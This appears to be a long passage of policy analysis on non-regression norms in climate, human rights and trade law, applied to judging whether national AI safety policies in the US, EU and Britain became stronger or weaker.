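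Senate approval does not necessarily prevent a president from withdrawing from a treaty. The Senate consented to the climate convention in 1992 without opposition, but Trump gave notice to leave it on his own authority. According to Just Security, the mainstream view among American lawyers is that a president may do this unless the Senate's resolution or an act of Congress has limited withdrawal. Congress had not passed such a limit for the convention.

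American states can keep their own targets. State laws remain in force after a change of president, but a governor cannot submit a pledge to the UN or regulate emissions in neighboring states.

Canada had tried national legislation. In 2007 the opposition parties, which then held a majority in parliament, passed a law requiring the government to prepare plans to meet the Kyoto target. Harper's government produced a plan that openly fell short. When an environmental group sued, the Federal Court held in 2008 that the question was for parliament, not judges. Harper won a majority in 2011, and parliament repealed the law the next year. The law had delayed very little, because the government never accepted it and the courts would not enforce it.

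Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 has lasted much longer. It set a legal target for 2050 and requires governments to set five-year limits on emissions well in advance, with advice from an independent committee. Governments led by both main parties have set these limits, and in 2019 a Conservative government tightened the 2050 target from an 80% cut to net zero. A minister can change the 2050 target only because of significant developments in climate science or in international law and policy. A new government that wanted to lower it for any other reason would have to ask parliament to change the law, which the Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch promised in 2025 to do.

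In New Zealand, for example, a 2019 law required methane emissions to fall by 24% to 47% from 2017 levels by 2050. In October 2025 a later government, which had the majority to legislate, announced that it would lower the target to between 14% and 24%. Under the law, ministers had to state the old and new numbers and defend them in parliament, so the reduction was clear without anyone having to work it out from a revised baseline.

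It is hard to say how much of Britain's record is due to the law. The act passed with almost no opposition, and a country with that much agreement might have kept its targets without the law. Such a law probably matters most when support has weakened but there is not yet a majority for repeal. Campaigners can then sue a government for missing a legal target, as they did in France, whereas an international no-backsliding norm gives them at most an argument about what the government should have done.

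## How human rights and trade law decide that a rule has been weakened

It was easy to see that New Zealand had lowered its methane target because the old and new laws each contained a number. Most laws are harder to compare. If a government shortens the notice employers must give before dismissing someone but doubles the compensation, it is unclear whether the law now protects workers better or worse. Human rights and trade lawyers have had to judge such changes without a common unit, and the results depend heavily on who has to prove the weakening and which excuses count.

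### Cuts that lower the protection of a right

The 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights commits states to rights such as housing, health care and social security. States don't have to secure these rights in full at once, but they must work towards them with the maximum resources available. A committee of 18 independent experts monitors the treaty and publishes interpretations called general comments, which are influential but do not bind states.

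In paragraph 9 of General Comment 3 (1990), the Committee wrote that states must still move "as expeditiously and effectively as possible" towards full realisation. It added that "any deliberately retrogressive measures", meaning deliberate steps that lower the existing protection of a right, would need the most careful consideration and full justification. *Unwinding Retrogression* traces the doctrine to the sentence on retrogressive measures. Lawyers have since read that sentence as forbidding states to undo their progress, but it allows a cut that the state can fully justify.

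The Committee set out a fuller test in General Comment 19, its 2007 interpretation of the right to social security. There is a "strong presumption" that the Covenant prohibits retrogressive measures. A state that takes one must prove that it first considered all the alternatives carefully, and that the measure is justified in light of all the Covenant rights and the full use of the state's resources.

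The Committee then looks at whether the government had a reasonable justification, examined the alternatives comprehensively and let the affected groups genuinely take part. It also considers whether the cut discriminates, whether it will have a sustained impact on the right or leave anyone without the minimum essential level of social security, and whether anyone in the country independently reviewed it. About half of these criteria concern how the government reached its decision, so the Committee can find fault without calculating how much protection people lost. Voigt and colleagues want to test climate pledges in a similar way, starting with the government's own analysis of its options.

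The state has to justify a reduction in protection, but someone must first show that protection fell. Greenpeace's case in Mexico failed at this first step, so it would have failed even under a presumption like the Committee's.

Since 2013, people have been able to complain to the Committee about states that accept this procedure. *Ben Djazia and Bellili v. Spain*, decided in 2017, concerned a couple with two small children who had been evicted from a rented home in Madrid after their lease ran out. The father had applied for public housing for years. Meanwhile, the regional government had sold almost 3,000 public homes and other units to investment companies to help balance its budget. The Committee treated the sale as retrogressive and held that Spain had not convincingly explained why it was necessary when the economic crisis had increased demand for such housing. This was one of several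 reasons the Committee found that Spain had violated the right to housing.

The direction of change was fairly clear in that case, because the region had fewer public homes and more people who needed them. It would have been harder to judge if the region had spent the proceeds on rent subsidies.

### Economic crisis as an excuse

Governments' most common excuse for a cut is a shortage of money, which the Committee accepts only in part. A government that cannot provide even the minimum level of social security must show that it has made every effort to use all its resources for that purpose. In 2012, during the European debt crisis, the Committee's chair wrote to all the parties with four conditions for austerity measures. A cut should be temporary, be necessary and proportionate, not discriminate, and protect the minimum core of each right. Critics say the last two conditions add little,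 because states must meet them even when they are not making cuts.

A report by the UN human rights commissioner set out similar criteria for states considering austerity, with a focus on women, migrants and older people (United Nations, 2013). Governments have also blamed their creditors for austerity. The Committee responded in a statement warning that borrowing states would violate the Covenant if they accepted loan conditions that required unjustifiable retrogressive measures (United Nations, 2016).

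These rules offer a solution to a problem that the Paris Agreement leaves open. Under the Committee's approach, the hypothetical state that pledged 30% before its economy collapsed could defend a new pledge of 28% by showing that it had looked for alternatives and would restore the target when conditions improved. This flexibility requires somebody to judge the defence, whereas comparing 28% with 30% requires no judgment.

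The strong presumption and the reversed burden of proof also have a gap, because they apply only to deliberately retrogressive measures. If a government leaves a benefit unchanged for ten years while prices rise by 5% a year, the benefit loses almost two-fifths of its buying power without any minister cutting it. General Comment 19 does list failures to act, including failures to enforce existing laws, among possible violations, but a complainant would have a harder time challenging slow erosion without that help.

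### The labour complaint against Guatemala

Trade negotiators had a narrower worry, that governments would win exports by letting companies mistreat workers or pollute. American trade agreements began to include clauses against this in the early 2000s, but most of these clauses apply only when a government weakens its protections "in a manner affecting trade".

In 2011, the United States complained that Guatemala was breaking CAFTA-DR, a free trade agreement between the United States, five Central American countries and the Dominican Republic. The agreement prohibits each party from failing to enforce its labour laws effectively, "through a sustained or recurring course of action or inaction", in a manner affecting trade. Guatemala had not repealed any of its labour laws, and its courts had ordered employers to reinstate and compensate workers dismissed during union organising. The United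 States alleged that the government had let the employers ignore those orders.

The clause therefore compares a state's enforcement with its own law. A government that had always enforced its law badly could be in breach without having moved backwards. A government could also repeal the law without breaching the clause, because it would have nothing left to enforce. Drafters who want to prevent both poor enforcement and repeal need a separate promise not to weaken the law.

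The CAFTA-DR Arbitral Panel's *In the Matter of Guatemala* (2017) held that a failure to enforce labour law meets the trade condition if it gives "some competitive advantage" to an employer engaged in trade between the parties. The panel rejected both sides' interpretations. Guatemala said that the United States had to show an unambiguous effect on trade and an intention to cause it, while the United States argued that any failure to enforce labour law would qualify because it saves employers money. Under the panel's test, the complainant doesn't have to prove intent. It also doesn't have to prove a change in prices, because a company might keep the savings as profit or exchange rates might hide their effect.

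The United States had to show that its claims were more likely true than not. The agreement also excused a state whose record reflected a reasonable use of discretion or a genuine decision about where to spend its enforcement budget. The panel required Guatemala to prove this excuse, because a foreign government would rarely have evidence of how Guatemalan officials had set their priorities. This division seems sensible, although Guatemala did not end up needing the excuse.

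For its main claim, the United States relied on eight employers, including port companies and clothing manufacturers. The port companies did not export, so the panel wanted proof that exporters had shipped goods from their port to other CAFTA-DR countries, that the port companies had served those exporters, that non-enforcement had cut the port companies' costs, and that they had passed on enough of the savings to give the exporters an advantage. The United States lacked adequate evidence of the last point. Most of the clothing manufacturers did export, and they had avoided paying money they owed to dismissed workers, but the panel could not tell whether the savings were large enough to give them an advantage.

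Only the failure to enforce the law at one clothing manufacturer, Avandia, met the test. The panel inferred an advantage because the government's inaction had removed, for a substantial time, the risk that Avandia's employees would organise or bargain collectively. But one case was not a "recurring" course of inaction, and the panel lacked evidence that it was a sustained one. The panel assumed for the sake of argument that Guatemala's failures together formed a sustained or recurring course, but it had no evidence that as a group they affected trade. The complaint failed, although the panel had found that Guatemala did not enforce its labour laws.

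A second claim, about labour inspections, also failed. The United States said workers from 70 coffee farms had filed more than 80 complaints since 2006. But most of its allegations about inspections concerned events after it requested a panel in August 2011, so they could not establish the breach. UN and International Labour Organization reports described problems across the country, but the panel did not base any finding on them because the US claim concerned particular workplaces.

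Critics say that the panel set a workable test and then applied a much stricter one. It wrote that a complainant need not show cost savings with any particular precision, yet it faulted the United States for not showing how much back pay the clothing manufacturers had avoided. I find the criticism persuasive because the panel could not order companies to hand over their accounts, and its rules did not provide for witnesses at the hearing. A complainant could easily be right that workers were mistreated but unable to prove the commercial benefit.

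Treaty drafters have since shifted the burden of proof to the accused state. Under the 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, a panel must presume that a failure to enforce labour law affects trade or investment unless the accused state proves otherwise. If this rule had governed the Guatemala case, the missing payroll figures would have weakened Guatemala's defence.

In 2021, another panel ruled on a European Union complaint that South Korean law restricted freedom of association. Korea argued that the labour chapter of its agreement with the EU covered only trade-related matters. The panel rejected this argument, but the clause it was applying obliged Korea to respect fundamental labour rights and did not contain the words "in a manner affecting trade". The ruling is therefore little help to someone complaining under a clause that contains them.

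### Levels of protection in the EU–UK agreement

The EU negotiated its 2020 trade agreement with Britain partly out of fear that Britain would deregulate after Brexit and undercut European companies. The preamble, as published by the Council of the EU, combines a wish to prevent "unfair competitive advantages" with a commitment to high levels of protection. In Article 387, reproduced in Travers Smith's *TCA level playing field provisions on labour and social policy*, each side promises not to "weaken or reduce" its labour and social protections below their levels at the end of 2020. Poor enforcement counts as a reduction. The promise covers only changes that affect trade or investment, a limit the legal scholar Hervey calls "the crucial part".

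Because the agreement refers to levels of protection, a government may rewrite its rules as long as workers remain as well protected as before. The agreement does not require a failure to be sustained or recurring. In *Protecting workers’ rights using the EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement*, a study for Britain's trade union federation, Ortino concludes that even one breach could support a case if the complainant proves an effect on trade or investment. The chapter excludes social security and pensions, the subject for which the UN Committee wrote its detailed test.

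Article 391 makes a similar promise about the environment, with a numerical floor for climate. Travers Smith's *TCA level playing field provisions on environment and climate change* reproduces the definition, which is the EU's target of a 40% cut in emissions by 2030 and Britain's share of it, including each side's carbon pricing. The EU has since raised its target to 55%, but later improvements do not raise the agreement's floor. The EU could therefore return to 40% without falling below it, even though that would be backsliding on its Paris pledge.

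If one side thinks the other has weakened its protections, it can ask for consultations and then for a panel of experts. The losing side may choose how to comply and does not have to follow the panel's recommendations. If it fails to comply, the other side can suspend trade benefits equal to the breach's effect on trade. The penalty is therefore small when a breach has little effect on trade, even if it has badly harmed workers.

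Under Article 411, either side can also take "rebalancing" measures, probably tariffs, if major differences between their rules have a material impact on trade. A government that raises its standards could use the article against a neighbour that has left its own unchanged, because the article covers such differences whether or not either side has weakened its rules. The article requires "reliable evidence", but it does not make clear which side would have to prove its case before a tribunal.

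No panel has yet decided a case under these articles. The closest to a dispute was over a 2023 British law that allowed employers in health, fire and rescue, schools, transport, nuclear decommissioning and border security to require some staff to work during a strike. The EU questioned the law that October, and Britain replied that the law complied with the agreement and had no impact on trade or investment. Parliament has since repealed it. The EU would probably have struggled to win, because services such as British fire brigades do not compete with French ones. Governments could weaken protections throughout such public services without breaching the agreement, and the same gap would affect AI safety rules that have little to do with trade.

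### One-way rules on opening services to foreign companies

In services trade, the one-way rule favours openness. Governments promise to limit barriers to foreign companies, and they may add one of two clauses. Under a standstill clause, a government may not become less open than it was when it signed. Under a ratchet clause, it also may not reverse any further opening it later chooses to make.

Suppose a country lets foreigners own up to 49% of a telephone company when it signs an agreement, and later raises the limit to 100%. With only a standstill clause, it could return to 49%, but with a ratchet clause, even lowering the limit to 90% would be a breach. A panel would compare the amended restriction with the one in force just before the amendment, and would not need to measure how the market had changed.

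The comparison is fairly simple because it covers only certain kinds of rules. According to the European Commission's *Positive and negative listing*, ratchet clauses govern limits on market access and discrimination against foreign companies. Governments can still introduce other rules that treat everyone alike, such as capital requirements for banks or standards for treating patients. A regulator could double its capital requirements without breaching the ratchet, as long as they applied equally to domestic and foreign banks.

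Governments also protect themselves with reservations, which list the laws or sectors they exempt. Some reservations cover only existing restrictions, and the ratchet usually applies to these. Others let a government add new restrictions anywhere in a sector. In Global Affairs Canada's *Text of the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement*, the agreement between Canada and the EU, the EU reserves the right to subject public utilities to public monopolies or give private operators exclusive rights. A state has to think of such exemptions before it signs, which is difficult in a fast-changing field.

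Even a written reservation may protect less than a government expects. The investment chapter of NAFTA, the former North American trade agreement, allowed similar reservations, and Canada used one to exempt a law under which a board oversaw oil projects off Newfoundland. In 2004 the board issued guidelines requiring the operators to spend specified amounts on research and development. Two American investors, Mobil and Murphy Oil, brought a claim in 2007. Global Affairs Canada's *NAFTA* reports that in May 2012 the tribunal rejected a claim about the general treatment of investors but held that the guidelines broke the rule against imposing such spending requirements.

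Canada argued that its reservation covered measures taken under the exempted law, and that its own courts had already found the guidelines consistent with that law. Two of the three arbitrators thought consistency with the law was necessary but not enough. According to Mondaq's *Requiring foreign investors to spend specific amounts in R&D violates NAFTA*, they required a new measure to fit the purpose of the reservation and to continue the approach that Canada had already taken under the exempted law. The third arbitrator, Sands, disagreed with the majority about the reservation in his *Partial Dissenting Opinion*. *Mobil v. Canada*, from the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD), suggests that his dissent may reduce the ruling's influence.

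ABLawg (2013), a Canadian law blog, called the majority's approach a "one-way ratchet". A government that uses only part of a power it has reserved may lose the rest. This gives a cautious government a reason to regulate up to the limit of its reservation from the start. Similarly, a government that can never lower a climate pledge has a reason to begin with a small one.

A complainant normally has to prove that a measure conflicts with the treaty. A reservation matters only once that conflict is shown. The state should then have to prove that its reservation applies, under the Guatemala panel's reasoning about excuses.

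### When a government swaps one protection for another

Governments often weaken one rule while strengthening another. A labour ministry might, for example, halve its factory inspections and spend the savings on lawyers for injured workers. Human rights law and trade law would treat this swap differently.

| Rule | What the decision-maker compares | Can a gain elsewhere make up for a loss? |
|---|---|---|
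| Covenant | People's enjoyment of a right before and after the change | Sometimes, if the state justifies it and protects the minimum |
| CAFTA-DR labour clause | Enforcement of existing law, and its effect on competition | Yes, if the state genuinely moved resources to a higher priority |
| EU–UK agreement | Protection now and at the end of 2020, and the effect on trade | Probably within one area, but not between areas |
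| Services ratchet | A restriction before and after its amendment | Generally not |

Under the Covenant, the ministry could cite the legal help as part of its justification, because the Committee considers all the rights together. But the Committee also looks at the effect on particular people and groups. If accidents rose among migrant workers who could not realistically use a lawyer, the gain to other workers would not resolve their complaint.

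The CAFTA-DR agreement gives the ministry more leeway. It expressly allows a state to shift enforcement resources to other labour matters with a higher priority, so Guatemala could have defended such a shift by showing that it made the decision in good faith, without having to show that workers were equally safe afterwards. This makes allowance for small budgets, but it also means that a state can let a protection lapse for an honest but mistaken reason.

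A services ratchet leaves governments the least room to justify a new restriction, because the comparison covers only the restriction that was amended. A country that lowered its limit on foreign ownership of telephone companies, for example, could not normally defend itself by pointing to a newly opened insurance market. This makes the outcome predictable, but a government can breach the clause even while its economy becomes more open overall.

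The EU–UK agreement comes closest to a rule on when stronger protections can make up for weaker ones. It defines the level of labour protection as what the law provides "overall" in each of several areas, including health and safety, working conditions and the consultation of employees. Britain could therefore argue that longer holidays made up for weaker limits on working hours, since both are working conditions, but it could not offset weaker safety rules with better consultation. The agreement gives a panel no method for weighing an extra week of holiday against a longer working day.

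## When a national AI safety policy counts as stronger than the one before

A government that rewrites its AI safety policy usually strengthens some parts and weakens others at the same time. It might exempt small developers from a rule, require more of large ones and delay the start date. No treaty specifies how to weigh these changes against each other.

### Why AI policy has nothing like tonnes

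A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whatever its source, so analysts can add emissions up. They can include methane too, once scientists have settled on a conversion factor. The dangers that AI policies address have no conversion factor. One rule may make it harder to get help with building a biological weapon, while another may stop a bank's software from rejecting loan applicants unfairly. Nobody knows how many unfair rejections are as bad as a tiny increase in the risk of a pandemic.

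A climate pledge states a result and leaves the government to choose the laws, while an AI safety policy mostly sets out the means, with the aim of preventing accidents.

Governments define general-purpose AI differently. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) checks official definitions for six features. Japan's and South Korea's definitions each contain four of the six, but they share only two. South Korea's refer to large scale and high impact, while Japan's refer to performing many tasks and serving as a foundation for other systems. South Korea's rules are also hard law and Japan's are soft law, so a reviewer would have to compare different duties on different sets of models.

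A policy with more legal force isn't always more detailed either. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that Singapore's voluntary guidance can describe a safety practice more precisely than a broadly worded statute. Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government request information and publicise noncompliance, but has no fines for companies. Whether such a law is stronger than Singapore's guidance depends on how much Japanese companies fear bad publicity.

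### Comparing policies part by part

One way to compare successive policies without a common unit of measurement is to break each into parts and check whether each part is stronger, weaker or unchanged.

| Part | What a fall looks like |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The rule applies to fewer models, companies or kinds of risk |
| Duties | Companies file a summary where they used to run tests |
| Checking | Companies assess themselves without an outside examiner |
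| Penalties | A warning replaces a fine |
| Start date | The duties begin later |
| State testing capacity | Officials have fewer staff or less access to models |

A new policy is clearly stronger than the previous one only if no part is weaker and at least one is stronger. Reviewers can apply this rule without deciding which part matters most, so even those with opposite views about AI should reach the same answer.

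However, the rule often gives no answer. If each of the six parts were equally likely to rise, fall or stay level, independently of the others, only about 17% of changes would be plainly stronger or plainly weaker. With three parts the share would be about 52%, so dividing a policy into more parts makes an answer less likely. The true share is probably higher, because a government that dislikes regulation, for example, will tend to lower several parts together.

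Suppose reviewers score a policy from 0 to 10 on coverage, duties and enforcement. The government then raises its compute threshold, which exempts many developers, but requires the rest to let outsiders test their models before release instead of just filing a summary of their own tests.

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 8 | 4 |
| Duties | 3 | 8 |
| Enforcement | 5 | 5 |
| Total with equal weights | 16 | 17 |
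| Total with coverage counted twice | 24 | 21 |

The part-by-part rule cannot rank the two policies, because coverage fell and duties rose. Adding up the scores can rank them, but the result depends on the weights. The new policy is weaker if coverage is weighted more than 1.25 times as heavily as duties.

The choice of weight is a guess about where the danger lies. Coverage deserves a low weight if the developers no longer covered make only weak models. But if one of them is about to train a very capable model, the lost coverage could matter more than everything else in the table. A reviewer would therefore need to know about the developers as well as the law.

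The scores are also less precise than they look. Reviewers can be confident that outside testing is more demanding than filing a summary, but not that it is exactly five points more demanding. If they had given the new duties a 6, the equally weighted total would have fallen from 16 to 15.

One could instead multiply the scores, which would sensibly give zero to a policy that applies to nobody or that nobody enforces. The old policy would then score 120 and the new one 160, a rise of a third, compared with a sixteenth under addition. But multiplication depends even more than addition on the scores being real quantities.

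### How an unchanged threshold changes in effect

A policy can also become stronger or weaker while its text stays the same. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations counts as posing systemic risk. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report incidents and protect it against hackers.

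As developers use more computation, more models pass any fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 165 models above 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. The projected number grows faster each year.

Covering more models may not improve protection, because someone has to examine them. Suppose an office can examine 20 models thoroughly, and the threshold covered exactly 20 when the law took effect. Once the threshold covers 165 models, the office can examine about one in eight. If the government then raises the threshold to 10²⁶, 81 models remain covered and the office can examine about one in four. The rule now covers about half as many models, but each gets about twice as much attention on average.

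Whether coverage fell depends on the baseline, as with Brazil's pledges. The new threshold covers 81 models, compared with 20 on the day the law took effect and 165 if the government had left the old threshold in place. A government defending the change would compare the 81 with the 20, while its critics would compare it with the 165. The critics' comparison is probably fairer because it applies both rules to the same models, but it counts a government as retreating even when it has only limited the growth in its rule's coverage.

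Heim and Koessler offer a reason to side with the government in the EU's case. They argue that the relevant provision refers to the most advanced models at any given time, because lawmakers would have named a date if they had meant a fixed one. On that reading, raising the threshold as the most advanced models improve leaves the policy as strong as it was.

Better methods, by contrast, weaken a fixed compute threshold, because they let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If a dangerous capability takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations today and the requirement halves every year, in three years a developer could reach it with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

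Something like this has already happened with strong models, though not necessarily dangerous ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 after a main training run that used 2.788 million hours of chip time, and its R1 model soon afterwards showed that further training could improve reasoning. By a standard rule of thumb based on the model's size and training data, V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, roughly a third of the EU's threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but officials have to notice it first.

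The same fixed number can therefore cover too many models and still miss some of the important ones. Heim and Koessler discuss replacing or supplementing it with tests of what models can do, estimates of risk, or "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in methods. Each would track the danger more closely but make it harder for an outsider to tell whether a government had changed the threshold.

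### The American order, its revocation and what replaced it

The United States changed direction twice in under three years. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). It directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report their training plans, the security of their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of safety tests. The requirement covered companies developing models that could pose serious security risks, such as helping amateurs make biological weapons, enabling powerful cyber-attacks or evading human control. Until the department set its own definition, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with a lower threshold for biological models.

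President Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed the *Executive Order on Removing Barriers To American Leadership In Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which required officials to review what agencies had done under the rescinded order and suspend or revise anything inconsistent with the new policy.

The next change came on 2 June 2026, when the White House issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed the National Security Agency (NSA) and other bodies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

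On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026), the accord commits the companies to four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. In December, the companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

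| Part | 2023 order | After January 2025 | June 2026 order | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations | None | Models above a classified cyber threshold | Six companies |
| Duties | Report plans, security and test results | None | Early access, if the developer agrees | Internal controls and audits |
| Checking | Commerce Department | None | NSA and other agencies | Auditors hired by the companies |
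| Penalties | Those of the Defense Production Act | None | None | None of its own |
| Start date | Within 90 days | – | Framework due within 60 days | December 2026 to January 2027 |
| State testing capacity | New AI Safety Institute | Institute remains, later under a new name | New classified tests | No change |

The revocation is the easiest case to judge. It weakened federal policy on advanced models, because everything in the first five rows fell and nothing rose. Less was lost in practice than on paper, because the Commerce Department never finished the rule for regular reports that it proposed in 2024, and the voluntary risk guidelines from NIST, the federal standards agency, stayed in place.

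By the same test, the June 2026 order was plainly stronger than what it replaced. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) also describes it as a turn towards caution. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The reduction to 30 days doesn't count as backsliding, because the draft was never policy.

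Comparing 2026 with 2023 is much harder. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that some tasks in the June order resemble tasks in Biden's. Giving officials the model itself goes further than reporting test results, and Biden's order required no external auditor or board committee. But reporting under Biden's order was compulsory, and the reports covered biological weapons and loss of control as well as cyber-attacks. The accord restores some of that breadth, but only for the companies that signed it. A voluntary promise that every leading developer keeps might protect people better than a legal duty that officials are slow to enforce. The December deadline for forming teams and hiring auditors will give the first sign of whether the companies are keeping their promise.

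The accord may also have some legal force, even though it is voluntary. Arnold & Porter warn that a signatory that breaks its commitments could face claims for deceptive practices, or action by the securities regulator if it has misled investors. These penalties would be for false statements, so a company could avoid the risk by promising less.

The sequence also raises a problem for any progression rule that compares each policy only with the one before it. Under such a rule, the United States would have failed once, in January 2025, and then passed twice, even if its policy at the end of 2026 was still weaker than the one it began with. Article 4.3 of the Paris Agreement has the same weakness, because it requires progression only beyond the "then current" pledge.

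### What outsiders cannot see

The June order's threshold is secret. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out that the government can therefore widen or narrow the scope of its review without telling anyone. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the voluntary framework officials drew up with developers in August is also confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework.

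There may be good reasons for the secrecy. A published test of cyber capabilities could help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold, or show an attacker what the NSA worries about. But other governments can't rely on a policy they can't read, and a reviewer can't record its coverage.

A public change of definition can have a similar effect. On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order mostly concerns vocabulary, but it also required a proposal within 60 days for a new legal definition. If Congress adopted a narrower one, every law that relies on the old term could cover fewer systems, even with its duties unchanged.

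Federal policy can also weaken protection by removing state rules. The White House (2026) has proposed a legislative framework that would override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. It was not law when a public database recorded it in July 2026. If Congress enacted it, residents of states with strict laws could lose substantial protection, which a reviewer who looked only at federal rules might miss.

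### The EU's delay and its new bans

The European Union both weakened and strengthened its AI Act in a single regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first large group of duties for high-risk systems was due to start. High-risk systems are those used where mistakes can do serious harm, such as software that screens job applicants. The rules for uses listed in the act's third annex will now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI built into regulated products will apply from August 2028.

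Since 2 December 2026, the same regulation has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It also gives the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, a larger role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Counting the new rules doesn't help much in judging them, because sources count them differently. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, describes two new paragraphs, while Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* counts three new provisions.

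An EU announcement, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, described the package as "safer and simpler rules". On the part-by-part test, the package is neither stronger nor weaker, because it delays the start date but increases coverage and checking. The gains and losses also go to different people, since a ban on fake nude images does not help a job applicant rejected by a faulty program in March 2027, before the delayed rules apply.

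Whether a policy counts as stronger than the one before depends on the date of the comparison. In early 2027, the EU has fewer duties in force than it would have had under its original timetable. In 2029, if nothing else changes, both the postponed duties and the bans will apply. A reviewer who looked only at the final state of the law would miss sixteen months of lost protection, much as a climate target for a single year does not count what a country emits before then.

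The delay probably also leaves more high-risk systems permanently outside the rules, because the AI Act largely exempts those already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design.

Moving a start date set in law nine days beforehand weakens a commitment on which other governments and companies may rely, even if nobody is immediately worse off. Defenders of the delay can reply that the high-risk duties had never applied, so nobody lost an existing protection. The duties also depend on technical standards that were still incomplete, which would have made it hard for companies to comply. Both points reduce the practical loss, though the commitment is still weaker.

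### Britain's renamed institute

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and changed its remit. The institute tests advanced models for the government and has no power over companies. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. In a letter published by the UK Parliament (2025), the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote that the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

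This looks narrower than the original remit. The Independent recalled that when the institute opened in 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, as being "deeply concerned". UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025) reported that the fact-checking charity Full Fact accused the government of downgrading its standards.

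Kyle replied that nothing had been lost. In a written statement on the UK Parliament website, he said the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". If he was right, the government dropped some words from the institute's remit and added a team, so its testing capacity rose. But if the institute had been doing useful work on bias and then stopped, coverage fell.

A reviewer could use the institute's records to judge whether the change made the policy stronger, by comparing its spending, staff and published tests on each type of risk in the year before the change and the year after. The announcements aren't enough, because a remit to study all risks is easy to announce, and the original wording may have exaggerated what a new institute could do. Work on bias may also have moved to another department, as Kyle suggested in his letter. If so, the reviewer would have to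 check whether that department had the staff to deal with it.

### What the existing indices measure

Several organisations already score countries on AI, but most of them measure something other than safety policy. Prabhakar and colleagues describe three such indexes. The Government AI Readiness Index rates how well each of 195 governments could use AI for public benefit. A government could rise in it by buying computers and training officials in the same year that it repealed its safety rules. The Global Index on Responsible AI covers 135 countries and jurisdictions with 38 indicators, including evidence on whether governments carry out their policies. The AGILE Index scores 40 countries on 43 indicators.

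Counting policies is no better a way to tell whether a country's AI safety policy has become stronger. The OECD's database (2026) lists Trump's January 2025 order as a US policy initiative and describes it as a move away from the previous approach of managing risks, but a simple count would include it as one more AI policy.

Prabhakar and colleagues propose an index much closer to what a progression norm would need. Reviewers collect all of a country's official AI instruments up to a chosen date, then score them on 25 criteria in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and economic and social benefit. Scores run from 1 (a search finds no provision) to 5 (the provision is detailed and complete), and reviewers must cite the text behind each score. When a government changes its policy, reviewers score a new version and keep the old one.

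By default, each category counts for a fifth of the total, but the categories contain different numbers of criteria. A criterion on privacy therefore counts for 5% of the total, one on safety standards for 4% and one on enforceability for 3.3%. These differences result from how the designers grouped the questions, not from a judgment that privacy matters 50% more than enforcement.

Equal weights also let gains elsewhere cancel out a loss in safety. If a country's safety score fell from 4 to 2 while its score for economic and social benefit rose from 2 to 4, the total would not change. Prabhakar and colleagues warn about this and advise readers to start with the categories. That is sensible, but it brings readers back to a part-by-part comparison, which gives no single answer when some parts improve and others get worse.

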